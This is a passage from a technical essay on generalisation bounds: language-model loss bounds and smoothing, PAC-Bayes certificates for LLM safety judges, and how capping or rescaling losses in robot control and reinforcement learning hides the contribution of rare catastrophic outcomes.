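| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Original model | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The original model predicts best, but its bound is useless because describing its weights takes too many bits. The model with the best bound often writes ungrammatical text. Versions with up to 849 million parameters gave bounds of 11.95 to 12.10 bits.

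To reduce computation, Lotfi and colleagues evaluated the training loss on only 10,000 documents. This adds a penalty to the bound that is proportional to the range of the capped loss. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.27 bits.

These bounds apply to the smoothed model. The original model's expected loss could still be infinite. Deploying the smoothed model with α = 0.01 would mean drawing about one token in a hundred at random from the whole vocabulary.

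The log loss also measures how unexpected a token is, not how harmful a mistake would be. If a model gives almost no probability to the correct digit in a drug dose, the smoothed loss is 22.25 bits, the same as for an equally unexpected surname. This adds 0.022 bits to the average for a document of 1,000 tokens.

### Later language-model bounds, and which of them are PAC-Bayes

Lotfi and colleagues used a union bound over models, weighted by a prior that favours short descriptions. With Δ for the range of the smoothed loss, it reads

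R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

For a posterior that puts all its mass on h, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)), so this bound has the same width as the basic PAC-Bayes bound at its best λ. But it applies only to single models, with no posterior distribution over them, so it isn't strictly a PAC-Bayes bound, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge.

A training set has far fewer documents than tokens, which limits how large a model a bound can certify when it counts documents as data points. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens instead, using a martingale inequality because tokens depend on one another. It reports non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters, stored with 2 to 4 bits per weight.

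Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened this approach with a variance term that they can compute from the training data. Like the other fully computable tail terms, it requires a maximum loss. They obtain this by smoothing and choose α analytically. Smoothing adds at most −ln(1 − α) to the training loss, while the cap contributes (B/n)·ln(V/α) to the penalty, where n is the number of tokens and B contains the model's description length. The sum is smallest at

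α = (B/n)/(1 + B/n).

The limit on the smoothed model's loss then exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

(B/n)·ln V + Σ√(B/n) + √(2B/n) + G,

where Σ measures how much the loss varies between tokens and G is the training loss added by storing the weights with fewer bits.

Finzi and colleagues illustrate the size of these terms for a typical model with V = 50,000, 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter. With these values, B/n is about 1/9 and the gap is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). Adding the training loss of about 2 nats gives 3.8, well below the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing. The 2024 inequality would give a gap of about 3.3 nats with the same inputs. But the best α here is 0.1, so the model with this guarantee would draw one token in ten at random.

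The guarantee also covers only contexts from the training text. It bounds the expected loss on the next token, averaged over those contexts, and doesn't extend to a new conversation. The proof combines a martingale inequality with a weighted union bound, so this too is not strictly a PAC-Bayes result.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) still uses the smoothed loss and its cap. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), which studies bounds for optimised prompts, points out that for many tasks one can avoid the unbounded log loss by counting errors instead.

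### Certificates for safety judges

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses a PAC-Bayes theorem in the strict sense to compute certificates for judges, which are language models that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. The theorem, from Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, holds for every posterior and every λ at once and is equivalent to the kl form. Lamb and colleagues apply it to posteriors that put all their mass on one judge, so the certificate covers the judge the operator deploys.

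They start from existing safety models and adjust them with very few numbers. For Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, the shortest adjustment uses one 2-bit number per layer and one shared 16-bit scale, or 80 bits. The prior's coding scheme adds 11 bits, so the divergence is about 63 nats, plus a few bits that record the analyst's choices. The original safety model adds nothing to the divergence because it was fixed before the certification data arrived.

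Such a divergence adds less than 0.01 to an error rate of 0.17 on BeaverTails, which has 300,567 labelled prompt–response pairs. On Egida, which has 792 pairs, it turns an error rate of 0.10 into a bound of about 0.27. Across five safety models, the certified error rates on BeaverTails range from 0.169 to 0.226. Ordinary low-rank updates need 0.8 million to 28 million bits and their certified error rates are 1, but their test error is 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower than that of the short versions.

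Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct label. Both losses have a maximum of 1 by definition, and both weigh all errors alike, so letting through instructions for a weapon counts the same as blocking a harmless recipe. If one pair in 100,000 is truly dangerous, a judge that misses every such pair has an error rate only 0.00001 higher than one that catches them all, and the best BeaverTails limit is 16,900 times that difference.

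### Robot control and reinforcement learning

In PAC-Bayes guarantees for robot controllers, a sample is usually one run in a randomly drawn environment, with its loss rescaled to [0,1]. Dividing by the largest possible loss C is harmless if the analyst multiplies the bound by C afterwards, as in the earlier kl calculations, but the bound on the rescaled loss is easy to misread.

Suppose two controllers each complete 10,000 training runs without a crash. An ordinary mistake has a loss of 1 and a crash has a loss of 1,000. Controller A makes a mistake in 5 per cent of runs, and controller B in every run. As before, the divergence is 20 and δ = 0.05.

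| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Average training cost | 0.05 | 1 |
| After division by 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| Basic bound, rescaled | 0.0340 | 0.0349 |
| Basic bound, original units | 34.0 | 34.9 |
| kl form, rescaled | 0.0031 | 0.0055 |
| kl form, original units | 3.1 | 5.5 |

The basic bound gives both controllers a rescaled limit of about 0.03, which looks excellent even though B fails in every run. The kl form separates them slightly better, but a twentyfold difference in ordinary loss still raises the limit only 1.8-fold. Rescaling moves the constant C from the bound into the units without strengthening the guarantee.

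Capping every loss at 1, as in the invented example, makes ordinary performance visible again. But without a separate term for losses above the cap, a crash with a probability of 1 in 100,000 adds only 0.00001 to the risk.

Guarantees for reinforcement learning also depend on the scale of the rewards. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results that need no prior or posterior. These results give the number of episodes an algorithm needs to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number is of order SAH³/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This formula has no term for the scale of the rewards, so it assumes a fixed one. If an analyst divides the rewards by C to fit that scale, an accuracy of ε in the original units becomes ε/C, and the number of episodes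 grows by a factor of C², which is a million when C = 1,000.

The benchmark is also relative, so a policy within ε of the best one may still crash too often if the best one does. For algorithms that learn from recorded data, Steier adds a coverage factor that compares the recorded states with those the new policy visits. If the factor is infinite, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

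### Real and imposed caps

The table shows where each maximum comes from and the most that an outcome with probability 1 in 100,000 can add to the risk.

| Loss | Largest value | Where the maximum comes from | Most the rare outcome can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss of the image classifiers | none | nowhere; an estimated K replaces it | no limit |
| Log loss of a smoothed language model | 22.25 bits | a change to the model | 0.0002 bits |
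| Error rate or Brier score of a judge | 1 | the choice to measure errors, not harm | 0.00001 |
| Control cost divided by 1,000 | 1 | a fact, if no run can cost more than 1,000 | 0.00001, or 0.01 in original units |
| Control cost capped at 1 | 1 | a change to the question | 0.00001 |
| Payment under a liability limit of 1,000 | 1,000 | a contract | 0.01 |

None of these bounds is for a loss that includes the actual harm from disasters, and no published non-vacuous bound for such a loss has been found. An exception is most likely in robot control, because losses there can include collisions.

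Some caps reflect real limits. The hypothesis-dependent ranges of Lemire Paquin and colleagues typically assume bounded inputs, which holds for digital images because the file format limits every pixel value. A liability limit is also real, but it caps only what the operator pays. If a crash with a probability of 1 in 100,000 does a million in damage and the operator pays at most 1,000, the crash adds 0.01 to the operator's risk and 10 to society's. A valid certificate for the operator would therefore leave out 99.9 per cent of the expected damage.

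Engineers can also create a real cap by changing the system, as smoothing does for a language model. A speed limiter can make the worst possible collision less severe, and a trading program without credit can't lose more than the money in its account. Such changes improve the certificate as well as the outcome. If a limiter reduced controller A's largest possible crash loss from 1,000 to 10, the kl limit for the same training record would fall from 3.1 to 0.12.
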